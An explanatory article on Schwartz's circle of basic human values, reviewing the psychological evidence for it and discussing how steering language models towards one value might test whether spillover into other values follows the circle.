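# Steering language models with Schwartz's circle of basic human values

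## The circle of values and what steering means

The theory of basic human values describes the broad goals that people treat as important in life. It holds that people everywhere recognise the same values, among them security, achievement and benevolence, and that these values form a circle in which each value supports its neighbours and conflicts with those opposite it. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published the main statement of the theory in 1992. Researchers have since used it in hundreds of studies of attitudes, personality and behaviour.

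More recently, researchers have applied the circle to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They use it to measure which values a model's text expresses and to change those values on purpose. Changing values in this way is called steering. The researchers choose a target value to raise or lower, and any change in the other values is called spillover. If the circle applies to models, spillover should be predictable: raising the target value should also raise its neighbours and lower the values opposite it.

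### Values and priorities

*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines a basic value as a goal that applies across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle for a person or group. Security and independence are broad enough to meet this definition, but thirst and a liking for blue ties are not. These examples come from *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994).

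Most people hold all of the basic values to some degree but rank them differently. A value priority is the importance of one value relative to the same person's other values. Priorities matter because almost any action has implications for several values at once (Schwartz, 2022), so the trade-off among them guides what a person does. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* illustrates this with an experiment in which 90 Israeli participants filled in a values survey and then divided money between themselves and an unidentified partner. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% chose the cooperative split. In every other group, including people who rated both values high, between 35% and 43% did.

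### The ten values and their order

Schwartz derived the values from three requirements that he considers universal: the biological needs of individuals, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, because groups hold together only if their members restrain impulses that would hurt others. The table lists the ten values in their order around the circle, so universalism, in the last row, is next to self-direction, in the first.

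| Value | Goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independence in thinking and acting | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure and the gratification of the senses | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
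| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of actions that would upset others or break social norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Commitment to the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people with whom one has regular contact | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

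The four higher-order groups form two axes. Openness to change (valuing independence and new experience) is opposite conservation (valuing order, self-restriction and preserving the past). Self-enhancement (pursuing one's own success and dominance) is opposite self-transcendence (concern for the interests of others).

Schwartz divides the circle in two other ways. One separates values that mainly regulate personal interests (from power round to self-direction) from values that mainly regulate relations with others. The other separates values that help people cope with anxiety, such as security and conformity, from values that express growth, such as self-direction and universalism. Achievement falls on the boundary between these last two groups, since success can both relieve anxiety and confirm a person's sense of competence.

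### Why the theory predicts a circle

The argument starts from the fact that an action taken in pursuit of one goal helps some other goals and hinders others. Working for personal success tends to get in the way of helping people who need one's time, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Following inherited customs leaves less room for novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. But behaving in ways that one's close group approves of serves both benevolence and conformity.

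Besides conflicts between values, the theory claims that each value shares part of its motivation with the value next to it, which is why the values form a circle and not just pairs of opposites. Achievement and power both involve social superiority and esteem. Power and security both involve controlling threats, security and tradition both preserve existing arrangements, and tradition and benevolence both express devotion to one's own group. Benevolence and universalism share a concern for others, while universalism and self-direction share a reliance on one's own judgement and a comfort with diversity. Self-direction and stimulation share an interest in novelty, and stimulation and hedonism share a desire for pleasant arousal. Hedonism and achievement share a focus on satisfying oneself, which completes the circle.

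Schwartz and his co-authors compare the circle of values to the circle of colours. The motivations shade into each other, and the borders between named values are drawn for convenience, like the border between blue and green. When scoring texts or survey answers, confusing conformity with tradition is therefore a much smaller error than confusing it with self-direction.

Schwartz notes that people can and do pursue opposing values despite the conflict between them, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings. A person may be ambitious at work and generous at home. A language model can presumably do the same, giving a cautious answer to one question and an adventurous answer to the next. A model that expresses opposing values across many conversations therefore does not by itself contradict the theory.

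Most drawings of the circle show neater slices than the theory describes. Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement, though Schwartz and colleagues report that it lies nearer to openness in about two-thirds of samples. Tradition and conformity share a single wedge in the original model, with conformity towards the centre and tradition on the outside. Both involve subordinating oneself to what others expect, but tradition opposes the openness values more strongly. Schwartz did not foresee this arrangement, and he changed an earlier version of the model because it appeared in the survey data.

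In *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) interpret Schwartz's theory as proposing a quasi-circumplex model, which fixes the order of the values but lets the gaps between neighbours vary. They distinguish this from a circulant model, which has equal gaps. Drawing the ten values at intervals of 36 degrees is therefore a simplification. A value directly across from another on such a drawing is probably an opponent, but not necessarily its strongest one.

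### Nineteen values, and a twentieth

If the circle is continuous, researchers can divide it into as many values as they find useful. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided it into nineteen, because some of the ten values had definitions that covered more than one goal, and treating each as a single value hid differences. Security, for example, covered both the stability of society and one's own safety. In a study of attitudes to immigration in Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for one's own safety did not.

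To decide which values to split, the team looked for distinct goals within each definition, then checked whether the matching survey items formed separate clusters in earlier data, which included maps from 344 samples in 83 countries. Stimulation, hedonism and achievement were not split. Self-direction, power, security, conformity and benevolence each became two values, and universalism became three. The team also identified two values at the borders between others. Face, the wish to protect one's public image, lies between power and security. Humility, which earlier questionnaires had mixed in with tradition, lies between conformity and benevolence.

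| Value in the 2012 circle | Goal |
|---|---|
| Self-direction–thought | Freedom to develop one's own ideas and abilities |
| Self-direction–action | Freedom to decide what one does |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Achievement | Success by social standards |
| Power–dominance | Control over people |
| Power–resources | Control over material and social resources |
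| Face | Protecting one's public image and avoiding humiliation |
| Security–personal | Safety in one's immediate surroundings |
| Security–societal | Safety and stability in society at large |
| Tradition | Keeping up cultural, family or religious traditions |
| Conformity–rules | Obeying rules, laws and formal obligations |
| Conformity–interpersonal | Not upsetting or harming other people |
| Humility | Recognising one's smallness in the larger scheme of things |
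| Benevolence–dependability | Being a reliable member of one's group |
| Benevolence–caring | Devotion to the welfare of one's group |
| Universalism–concern | Equality, justice and protection for everyone |
| Universalism–nature | Preserving the natural environment |
| Universalism–tolerance | Accepting and understanding people unlike oneself |

The rows follow the published list, but on the circle Schwartz and colleagues put benevolence–dependability after benevolence–caring, next to universalism–concern. They had little earlier evidence for dependability as a separate value. They also call the position of universalism–nature uncertain, because it changed places with benevolence in more than half of the samples that used one of the two older questionnaires. Since the nineteen values cover the same range as the original ten, a researcher can merge neighbouring values to return to the ten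 or to the four groups.

Much of the research on values in language uses a list of twenty categories that Johannes Kiesel and colleagues drew up in 2022 to identify the values behind arguments. The list keeps Schwartz's nineteen values and adds "Universalism: Objectivity", the goal of seeking the truth and thinking in a rational, unbiased way. Schwartz's nineteen-value questionnaire has no items for this category, so its place on the circle is based on its name and definition, not on survey data.

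Language researchers also tend to assume that the values are evenly spaced, which the psychologists left open. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, place the nineteen values at equal angles and measure the distance between any two as the shorter arc between them, divided by half the circle. Neighbours are then about 0.11 apart. Because nineteen is an odd number, no value has an exact opposite, and the largest possible distance is 18/19, or about 0.95. This measure is convenient, but a method that relies on it can go wrong where the human data show values bunched together.

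### Questionnaires and centering

Schwartz's first instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, names values directly. Respondents rate 56 items, each with a short gloss, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)", as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from 7 (of supreme importance) through 0 (not important) to −1 (opposed to the respondent's values). It has more steps at the top because people regard most values as at least mildly important. Before rating each list of items, respondents choose their most and least important values as reference points for the rest.

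That format is hard for children and for people without much schooling in abstract thinking, so Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ. Each item describes a person without mentioning values, for instance a man who wants a lot of money and expensive things. Respondents rate how much they resemble that person on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Those who see a strong likeness to the man in this example score high on power. The original version has 40 portraits. The European Social Survey, a large survey run every two years, adopted a version with 21. *Revision and Cross-Cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-Completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) revises that version for people who fill it in on their own. The PVQ-RR has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values. A respondent's value profile is the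 full list of their scores on the ten or nineteen values.

Some people rate everything highly, which distorts raw scores. Schwartz found that this habit makes more than 80% of the correlations among the 56 survey items positive, even between values that should conflict. For example, universalism and security have a weak positive correlation in raw ratings but a negative one after correction. The usual correction is centering, which subtracts a person's average answer from each of their value scores.

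GESIS, the German social science institute that documents the 21-item version, lists items 5 and 14 as the two security items and recommends coding all answers so that 6 means "very much like me". Suppose a respondent answers 4 and 5 on these items, which gives her a raw security score of 4.5. If her 21 answers add up to 105, her average is 5.0 and her centered security score is −0.5, so security matters less to her than her values do on average. Another respondent has the same raw score, but his answers add up to 84. His average is 4.0 and his centered score is +0.5, so security matters more to him than his values do on average.

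Centering can make a change in one value look like spillover into others. Suppose the second respondent raises both security answers by one point and leaves the other nineteen alone. His average rises by 2/21, or about 0.1, so every other centered score drops by that amount, although his view of those values has not changed. This drop is the same for every other value, whereas the circle predicts a difference between neighbours and opposites. A test of the circle has to find that difference. Schwartz's manual for the 57-item version, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), separates the analyses that should use centering from those that should not.

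### The cosine prediction

The circle also leads to a prediction about anything outside it that has to do with values, such as age, voting or a personality trait. If the outside variable correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the other values should become steadily less positive in both directions round the circle, down to a lowest point on the far side. Plotted in order, the ten correlations rise and fall once, like a wave. Zacharopoulos, Hanel and colleagues, in *Nonlinear Associations between Human Values and Neuroanatomy*, state the prediction as a sine wave, which is the same curve as a cosine with a different starting point. As a formula:

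r = m + A × cos(θ − φ)

Here r is the correlation with a value at angle θ, φ is the angle at which the correlation peaks, A is the height of the wave, and m is the average of all the correlations. A variable unrelated to values would have an A close to zero.

Age is a clear example. Among about 35,000 respondents in 20 countries, Schwartz reports correlations with age of .26 for security, .32 for conformity, .33 for tradition, .13 for benevolence, .15 for universalism, −.08 for self-direction, −.37 for stimulation, −.33 for hedonism, −.26 for achievement and −.09 for power. The correlations rise to tradition, fall to stimulation and then rise again, except for a small increase from benevolence to universalism during the fall. A cosine fitted to the ten correlations, with the values spaced 36 degrees apart around the circle, accounts for about 93% of their variation.

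Other variables fit a cosine less well. Schwartz reports how the values of 151 Jewish teachers in Israel correlated with their readiness for social contact with Israeli Arabs. The correlation was highest for universalism (.40) and fell in both directions around the circle to tradition (−.41), nearly the order he had predicted. With even spacing, however, the value directly across from universalism is power, and its correlation was .05. Schwartz had expected it to be near zero because he thought such contact had little bearing on power in Israel. The same cosine fit accounts for only 64% to 72% of the variation, depending on whether conformity or tradition comes first in the order.

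So the cosine is a stricter claim than Schwartz's, which concerns only the order of the correlations. The cosine also specifies the shape of the curve and puts its lowest point exactly opposite its highest. Hanel, Zacharopoulos and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting sinusoidal patterns from circumplex models of psychological constructs*, built an index of how closely data follow this curve and found an adequate to very good fit for two-thirds of the variables in the European Social Survey. A departure from the cosine, in a person or a model, is therefore weak evidence against the circle unless the correlations are also out of order.

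### How researchers steer a language model

A language model produces text one small piece at a time by calculating which piece is likely to come next. The calculation depends on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Researchers can intervene at several points in this process.

A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. It can contain a question, background material or an instruction, such as to answer as someone who values security above all. Changing the prompt does not change the model's weights, so an instruction affects the answers only while it remains in the text the model is processing.

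Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples, and it changes the model's weights. It turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text from a very large collection, into an instruction-tuned model. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on answers that express a target value, after which it tends to express that value without being instructed to.

Yeste and Rosso used both approaches, although to detect values in sentences rather than to steer a model. They described the value circle in a prompt to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large instruction-tuned model, and separately fine-tuned a much smaller model, DeBERTa, on about 45,000 labelled sentences. The description changed the large model's answers, but they were still worse than those of the small model combined with a scoring rule based on the circle.

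An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at a given layer, or stage of processing, for each piece of text. The list typically has thousands of entries, so we can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Texts that differ in meaning tend to produce different activations.

A steering vector is a direction in that space. To get one for security, researchers might average the activations for texts that express security, then subtract the average for texts that do not. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model generates text can make security more prominent in the output, and subtracting it can make security less prominent. Neither requires changing the prompt or the weights.

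The circle gives the same forecast for each of these methods. If a researcher raises security, its neighbours (power on one side, conformity and tradition on the other) should show the most positive changes, and the values around self-direction and stimulation the most negative. This forecast goes beyond the human data above, because those correlations compare many people at one time, while steering changes a single model. People who value security more may value stimulation less because of their upbringing or age, so the correlations don't guarantee that raising one value in a model will lower the other.

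## Evidence for the circle in people

Most of the evidence for the value circle comes from surveys that people answer once. Researchers correlate the answers across respondents and check whether the values fall in the order the theory predicts. Far fewer studies examine the priorities of single individuals, or change one value and measure the effect on the others.

### From correlations to a map

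The usual method is multidimensional scaling (MDS), which turns a table of correlations into a map. Each value or survey item is a point, with strongly correlated points placed close together and negatively correlated ones far apart.

Suppose a survey of four values gives the correlations below, which are invented for illustration. Subtracting each correlation from 1 is a simple way to turn it into a distance.

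| Pair | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation and achievement | .1 | 0.9 |
| Tradition and benevolence | .1 | 0.9 |
| Achievement and tradition | −.2 | 1.2 |
| Benevolence and stimulation | −.2 | 1.2 |
| Stimulation and tradition | −.5 | 1.5 |
| Achievement and benevolence | −.5 | 1.5 |

Stimulation and achievement must lie 0.9 apart, and tradition must lie 1.2 from achievement and 1.5 from stimulation. Since 0.9² + 1.2² = 1.5², these three points form a right triangle with the right angle at achievement. Only one position is then left for benevolence, and it completes a rectangle. The corners of a rectangle lie on a circle, and their order around it is stimulation, achievement, tradition and benevolence, the same as in Schwartz's theory.

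The calculation uses only the correlations, so it doesn't guarantee this result. If people who valued tradition also tended to value stimulation, those two points would be closer together and the order could change. The map has no fixed top or bottom, so researchers can rotate or flip it to compare it with another.

Real surveys have dozens of items, and no flat map can reproduce all the distances between them exactly. Ordinal MDS therefore preserves only the ranking of the distances, as closely as possible, so that the most strongly correlated pair is closest together, the next pair second closest, and so on. *The structural organization of human values* applied it to the European Social Survey, partly because the map makes it easy to see which values respondents distinguish. The researcher checks whether the items for each value occupy their own region and whether the regions appear in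 the predicted order.

### The main survey tests

Schwartz's *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992) brought together survey data from 20 countries. He identified ten distinct values and found that most survey items had a reasonably similar meaning in most groups. The values were organised along two dimensions, the axes of the circle. But Schwartz had adjusted the model to fit survey data, for example in where he placed tradition, so later samples are a fairer test.

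In *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values*, Schwartz and Lilach Sagiv analysed 88 samples from 40 countries and again found the ten values and both dimensions. Individual items matched less closely. In the average sample, about 16% of them (roughly nine of 56) fell outside the region of the value they were meant to measure.

Earlier support for the theory depended on researchers judging maps by eye. Schwartz and Boehnke (2004), in *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis*, replaced that judgement with a statistical test. In a confirmatory factor analysis, researchers state in advance which items measure which value and how the values should correlate, then calculate how far the real correlations differ from those predictions. For a circle, the main prediction is that correlations fall as the distance between values grows. The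 test used new data from 10,857 people in 27 countries, in two sets of 23 samples. Both sets supported the ten values and the idea that they form a continuum. A circle with unevenly spaced values fitted the data better than an evenly spaced one.

Even if the circle holds on average, individual samples depart from it, partly by chance. Two groups of 200 people from the same city will give slightly different correlations and so slightly different maps. In *Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures* (2008), Johnny Fontaine and colleagues examined how much of this variation chance could explain, using a student sample and a teacher sample from each of 38 countries. The theory described the average map very well, and chance explained some but not all of the departures from it. Student samples fitted the theory better than teacher samples, and Western samples better than non-Western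 ones. The remaining departures were also related to development, with respondents in more developed countries separating growth values such as self-direction more sharply from protection values such as security.

When Schwartz and colleagues divided the circle into nineteen values in 2012, they tested the new version on 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries. Confirmatory factor analysis and MDS both supported the distinction between the nineteen values. The researchers wrote in the abstract that the MDS maps "largely" supported the predicted order.

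Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, then ran a much larger test with the final, 57-item questionnaire, covering 53,472 respondents and 32 language versions. The data came from researchers who had asked Schwartz for the questionnaire and agreed to send him their results, so the samples differ in age, recruitment and whether people answered on paper or online. Schwartz and Cieciuch argue that this variety makes the test stricter, because it lowers the chance of finding the same structure everywhere.

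With every group weighted equally in the pooled data, all nineteen values appeared in the predicted order, but their spacing was uneven. Values in the same higher-order group clustered slightly, and face and humility, the two values new to the 2012 version, filled what would otherwise have been large gaps between these groups. Yeste and Rosso used equal angles for language data, which leaves out this clustering.

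Societal security also lay closer to the centre of the map than the other values, because it correlated more positively with the universalism values than expected from its position on the circle. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that both express an interest in the well-being of the wider society. If steering a model towards societal security also raised universalism, the result would conflict with the circle as drawn but be consistent with the human data.

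Schwartz and Cieciuch rotated each group's map to match the pooled one and calculated Tucker's phi, a measure of similarity that reaches 1 when two patterns are the same. They treated values above .90 as a match. All 49 groups matched on the dimension that separates personal from social values. On the dimension that separates growth from protection, 40 matched, and three of the other nine, Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines, fell below .85, a clear mismatch. Because the pooled map is the groups' own average, these figures measure how closely the groups agree with one another. The pooled map itself is the evidence that the average agrees with the theory.

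How clearly the circle appears depends heavily on the questionnaire. Schwartz and Cieciuch report that a similar analysis of 53 teacher samples that had answered the older Schwartz Value Survey gave an average similarity of .525 for the ten values. With the 57-item questionnaire, the average was .953. A blurred circle in a single sample can therefore result from poor measurement, and the same may be true of a blurred circle in a language model.

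### Samples beyond students and rich countries

China is one of the few large non-Western countries with a substantial recent test. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese version of the 57-item questionnaire, given to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60, consistently measures the nineteen values and the four higher-order groups. The Chinese sample in the 49-group study had 1,201 people with an average age of 24.

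Elsewhere the coverage is limited despite the large number of countries. Many of the samples from poorer countries in the 49-group study are small and consist mostly of young people. Ghana has 400 respondents with an average age of 23, who answered in English, and Vietnam has 749 with an average age of 20. Most of the 49 are convenience samples, meaning that researchers recruited whoever was easy to reach. In countries where many adults have little schooling, people who can fill in a long questionnaire are also unrepresentative of the population. These samples provide little evidence about foragers or subsistence farmers.

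It is also unclear whether ten values are enough, since a value missing from the questionnaire cannot appear on the map. De Wet and colleagues (2022) note that Schwartz, after testing the theory on almost 26,000 people in 44 countries, wrote that the question "cannot be answered definitively". He could, however, fit virtually all the specific values on lists from different cultures into one of the ten. A steering method could therefore shift something people care about without the change showing up in any of the ten scores.

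### Three objections to the survey evidence

Some critics argue that the questionnaires cannot tell neighbouring values apart. Desirée Knoppen and Willem Saris showed in 2009 that the 21-item version, which has only two items for most values, separated the ten values poorly. In *Bringing Values Back In* (2008), Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz had already tested that version in 20 countries and had to merge some neighbouring values, leaving only seven they could distinguish.

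Part of the reply is that the theory predicts high correlations between neighbouring values, since it describes a continuum. But if two values cannot be separated at all, there is no point in reporting them as two. Schwartz accepted that the measurement needed work and joined the critics to write *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* (Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz). The paper addresses the problem that very similar items measure a value consistently but cover only part of it, while varied items cover more of it but correlate less with each other.

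The 57-item questionnaire solves much of this problem. Schwartz and Cieciuch ran a separate factor analysis for each of the four sectors of the circle to test whether the narrower values within it could be told apart. The self-transcendence values separated in practically every group, and the openness and conservation values in more than 80% of groups. Achievement and the two power values separated in only 22 of the 49 groups. The model fitted the other groups after Schwartz and Cieciuch adjusted it, but a fit achieved by adjusting the model after seeing the data is weaker evidence. Humility also remains a problem, because answers to its three items agreed well enough to meet the study's standard of reliability in only four groups.

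A second objection is that the map is often closer to an ellipse than to a circle. Micha Strack and Henrik Dobewall argue this in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries* (2012), using 98 European Social Survey samples from 33 countries. They divided the variation in people's answers into three parts: a general tendency to agree with items, the contrast between personal and social values, and the contrast between growth and protection values. The growth–protection contrast accounted for 22% of the variation in Austria in 2002, but less than 5% in samples from Romania, Turkey, Ukraine, Hungary and Slovakia, and 2% in the lowest sample. An axis's length on the map depends on the square root of its variance, so this axis was about 3.3 times as long in Austria as in the lowest sample. The size of the contrast correlated at .76 with an index of socioeconomic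 development.

Steinmetz and colleagues found something similar in their meta-analysis of 318 studies. They sorted countries into eight clusters, two of which clearly did not fit the circle. One of those two was made up of Eastern European samples from the European Social Survey.

Defenders of the theory accept the pattern, which Fontaine and colleagues, Schwartz among them, had already reported. In the 49-group study, the Human Development Index (a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy) correlated at .48 with how well a group matched the average map on the growth–protection dimension. Schwartz and Cieciuch attribute this to development giving people more freedom to choose goals of individual growth. That may be right, but it implies that the strength of the opposition between values depends on people's circumstances. On a flattened map, the values can keep their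 order even when opposites across the short axis barely conflict. The evidence therefore supports a universal order of values much better than a universal degree of conflict between them.

The last common objection concerns comparing scores between countries. A fair comparison of averages requires that two people with the same priorities give the same answers wherever they live, a condition called scalar invariance. Without it, a higher national average for power may only reflect how people in that country use the scale. Schwartz and Cieciuch did not find scalar invariance in any of the four sectors of the circle. In the shorter questionnaire, even the seven merged values did not meet this condition, as Jan Cieciuch and colleagues explain in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*.

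However, the circle depends on correlations rather than averages. Comparing correlations across groups requires metric invariance, which means that each item is equally closely tied to its value in every group. Schwartz and Cieciuch found metric invariance for the values in three of the four sectors, and came close for self-enhancement after adjustments. So the objection undermines rankings of countries by their values more than it undermines the circle.

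### Three claims about the circle

People who say that values form a circle can mean three different things, and the evidence for each is different.

The between-person claim is that people who value security more than average tend to value stimulation less than average. All the survey tests above are tests of this claim.

The within-person claim is about one person's priorities. If she ranks security highest, she should rank conformity fairly high and stimulation low.

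The change claim concerns how a person's other values shift when something makes one value more important to her. For example, if security becomes more important, conformity should too, and stimulation should become less important.

A correlation between people does not establish the change claim or show what one person's priorities look like. In the 49-group study, the median of the centered group averages was +0.60 for self-direction–action, −0.11 for stimulation, +0.23 for hedonism, −1.40 for power–dominance, +0.32 for societal security, −0.72 for tradition and +0.79 for benevolence–caring. These medians rise and fall several times around the circle, whereas a person whose priorities followed a simple wave would have one peak and one low point.

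The same data still produced a perfectly ordered map. Correlations don't depend on a value's average rating, only on who rates it higher or lower than other people do. Almost everyone ranks power near the bottom, but people who rank it higher than others do also tend to care more about achievement.

### Priorities within one person

Psychologists have tested the within-person claim with an unfolding model, which places each person as a point on the same map as the values. The closer a value is to a person's point, the more important it should be to that person.

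In the rectangle from the earlier example, suppose a person's point lies on the side between tradition and achievement, 0.2 from the tradition corner. The point is then about 0.9 from benevolence, 1.0 from achievement and 1.3 from stimulation, so the model predicts that she ranks tradition first, followed by benevolence, achievement and stimulation.

The model also rules out some rankings. For any point on the map, the squared distances to one pair of opposite corners add up to the same total as the squared distances to the other pair. So nobody can be closer to both tradition and stimulation, which are opposites, than to either achievement or benevolence. A person who ranked tradition and stimulation first and second would not fit anywhere on the map. If many people had such rankings, the map would need a different shape.

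Researchers fitted an unfolding model to data from five samples, collected with three value questionnaires. The samples included a representative one from Britain, a general one from the United States, and students in Britain and Iran. The method does not assume a circle, but one appeared in every sample, with the values largely in the predicted order. The model represented most individuals well, and researchers can also use it to identify those it represents badly.

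This is stronger evidence than a map based on correlations. If the unfolding model is correct, it mathematically implies that correlations across people will form a circle, but correlations can also form a circle when individuals' own priorities do not follow it. Unfolding can also represent the uneven averages above, because a value that few people rank highly can lie further out than the others, far from nearly everyone.

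The circle also appears when people compare what values mean instead of rating how important they are. *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies in which 1,086 people in the UK and Brazil judged how similar values were, sorted them into piles or arranged them in space. The resulting maps broadly agreed with Schwartz's model, both between and within participants.

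This complicates the usual explanation that the circle comes from conflicts people face when they act on their goals. People could know that obedience and daring are opposites without feeling torn between them. This matters even more for language models because they learn from text. A model could learn the circle from how people use value words, so a circular map of its values would not show that its priorities compete.

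### Changing one value and measuring the others

Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) ran the most direct human test of the change claim, reported in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*. They asked 175 students at Cardiff University to rank 16 values, four from each sector of the circle. Each student in the four experimental groups then saw an invented ranking, presented as the average for Cardiff students, that put the four values of one sector at the top. Students compared this ranking with their own, read an explanation of it that flattered their fellow students, and wrote an explanation themselves. A control group did a memory task.

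Afterwards everyone ranked a second set of 16 values, none of which had appeared in the first. Students who had seen loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace at the top now had to rank forgiveness, honesty, social justice and broad-mindedness, so they could not copy the ranking they had seen. The table shows how many places each sector moved, with positive numbers meaning greater importance. It leaves out nine students who had suspected the purpose of the study.

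| Sector the feedback favoured | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness to change | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| None (control group) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

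In all four experimental groups, the favoured sector rose two to three places and the opposite sector fell about two. The two sectors at right angles to the favoured one did not move significantly more than in the control group.

Rankings make this result look stronger than it is, because one value can only move up if another moves down. Maio and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it cannot explain which values moved down. If ranking alone were responsible, when self-transcendence rose 2.34 places, each of the other three sectors should have fallen about 0.8. Instead, self-enhancement fell 2.60 and the other two hardly moved. The invented rankings had also placed the opposite sector about level with the unrelated sectors, at an average rank of 10.5 compared with 10 or 11.

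I find the ranking objection less worrying than another possibility.

Students may have inferred from the feedback what their classmates were like, and then ranked the new values to match that impression. Someone who reads that her classmates care about the welfare of all humanity can guess that they do not put wealth first. The pattern would then come from her knowledge of what the values mean, as in the studies by Coelho and colleagues, rather than from a change in her own motivation. The experiment also measured the effect within a single session, in students who were mostly women, and Maio and colleagues themselves call the procedure heavy-handed.

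The experiment was also coarser than the theory. It compared four sectors rather than ten values, so it does not show whether raising security also raises power on one side and tradition on the other. The results do support the claim that values in the same sector rise together, while the opposite sector falls and the sectors at right angles stay roughly the same.

Maio and colleagues then ran four experiments on behaviour using priming, which means bringing an idea to mind without trying to change anyone's opinion of it. In one, 58 students unscrambled sentences containing words about security, self-direction or clothing, and then worked with a leaky pen and sticky crayons. The researchers scored how early each student asked for a new pen or used the cleaning wipes, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 3.21 after security words, 2.84 after clothing words and 2.30 after self-direction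 words. In another, 60 students answered quiz questions and could ask to learn more about the answers they did not know. They asked to learn more about 46% of these answers after self-direction words, 36% after neutral words and 24% after security words.

Both sets of averages were in the predicted order. The two value conditions differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the neutral condition on a standard two-sided test. In a third experiment, on modesty, the predicted effect appeared when students rated themselves on negative traits but not on positive ones.

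The last experiment, with 107 students, gave the clearest priming result. Students primed with achievement found more words in a puzzle than the control group and volunteered less time to help the researcher. Those primed with benevolence volunteered more time and found somewhat fewer words, though the difference in words fell just short of significance. Other laboratories have since failed to reproduce many similar priming effects, so these four experiments deserve less weight than the one on rankings.

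### Change over time

People's values also change outside experiments. *The structure of intraindividual value change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) reports four studies that followed people over time and differed in country, language, questionnaire and the interval between measurements. When a person's values changed, compatible values tended to move in the same direction and conflicting values in opposite directions. Values changed more in people who had been through more life-changing events, and age made little difference once the researchers accounted for those events.

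These studies cover real changes over longer periods, which the Cardiff experiment does not. But nobody controlled which value changed first, and a single event can affect several values at once. For example, becoming a mother often moves women's priorities towards stability and away from openness to change. The new responsibilities could produce both shifts directly, without one causing the other. More recent work has not settled this. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events* (2026), a meta-analysis, was designed to measure whether such events change people's values and by how much, without predicting a direction.

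### Why steering tests the change claim

Steering experiments on language models use the same design as the Cardiff experiment. Researchers deliberately raise one value and compare the model's other values before and after, which tests the change claim. Correlating answers across many models, or across many people played by one model, would test the between-person claim. Examining one unsteered model's value profile would test the within-person claim. Even if the results supported both of those claims, steering one value might not shift the others in the pattern the circle predicts.

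Experiments on models can also avoid some limits of the human experiments. Researchers can run the same model with and without the change, target each of the ten or nineteen values in turn, and use ratings so that a rise in one value does not force another down. They can also vary the strength of the change to see whether the spillover grows with it, which no one could do with a group of students.

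However, a model told to value security may value stimulation less because the two words have opposite associations in its training text, much as a Cardiff student might have guessed what her classmates cared about. This doesn't affect predictions of spillover, which are only about which values move, but it matters for anyone who wants to conclude that a model has competing motivations like a person's. If spillover in models turned out not to follow the circle, that would not count against Schwartz's theory, which is about people, but engineers would lose their reason to rely on it.

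## Measuring the values a model expresses

A steering experiment can be no more reliable than the value scores it compares. Researchers get these scores mainly by asking the model what it values, or by having people or another model score the values in text it has written. Both methods produce errors, some of which resemble the spillover that the circle predicts.

### Questionnaires for models

The simplest method is to give the model the Portrait Values Questionnaire and score its answers the same way as a person's. This makes the results easy to compare with human data, and centering the scores removes any general tendency to agree.

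*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to doubt models' answers to standard value questionnaires. Models have probably been trained on the questionnaires, so they may repeat familiar answers. The items are also abstract, and a model's answers to them may not match what it writes when a user brings a concrete problem.

A model instructed to value security can agree with questionnaire items about security because they match the instruction, even if its advice to users stays the same. A higher questionnaire score is therefore weak evidence that steering has changed anything else.

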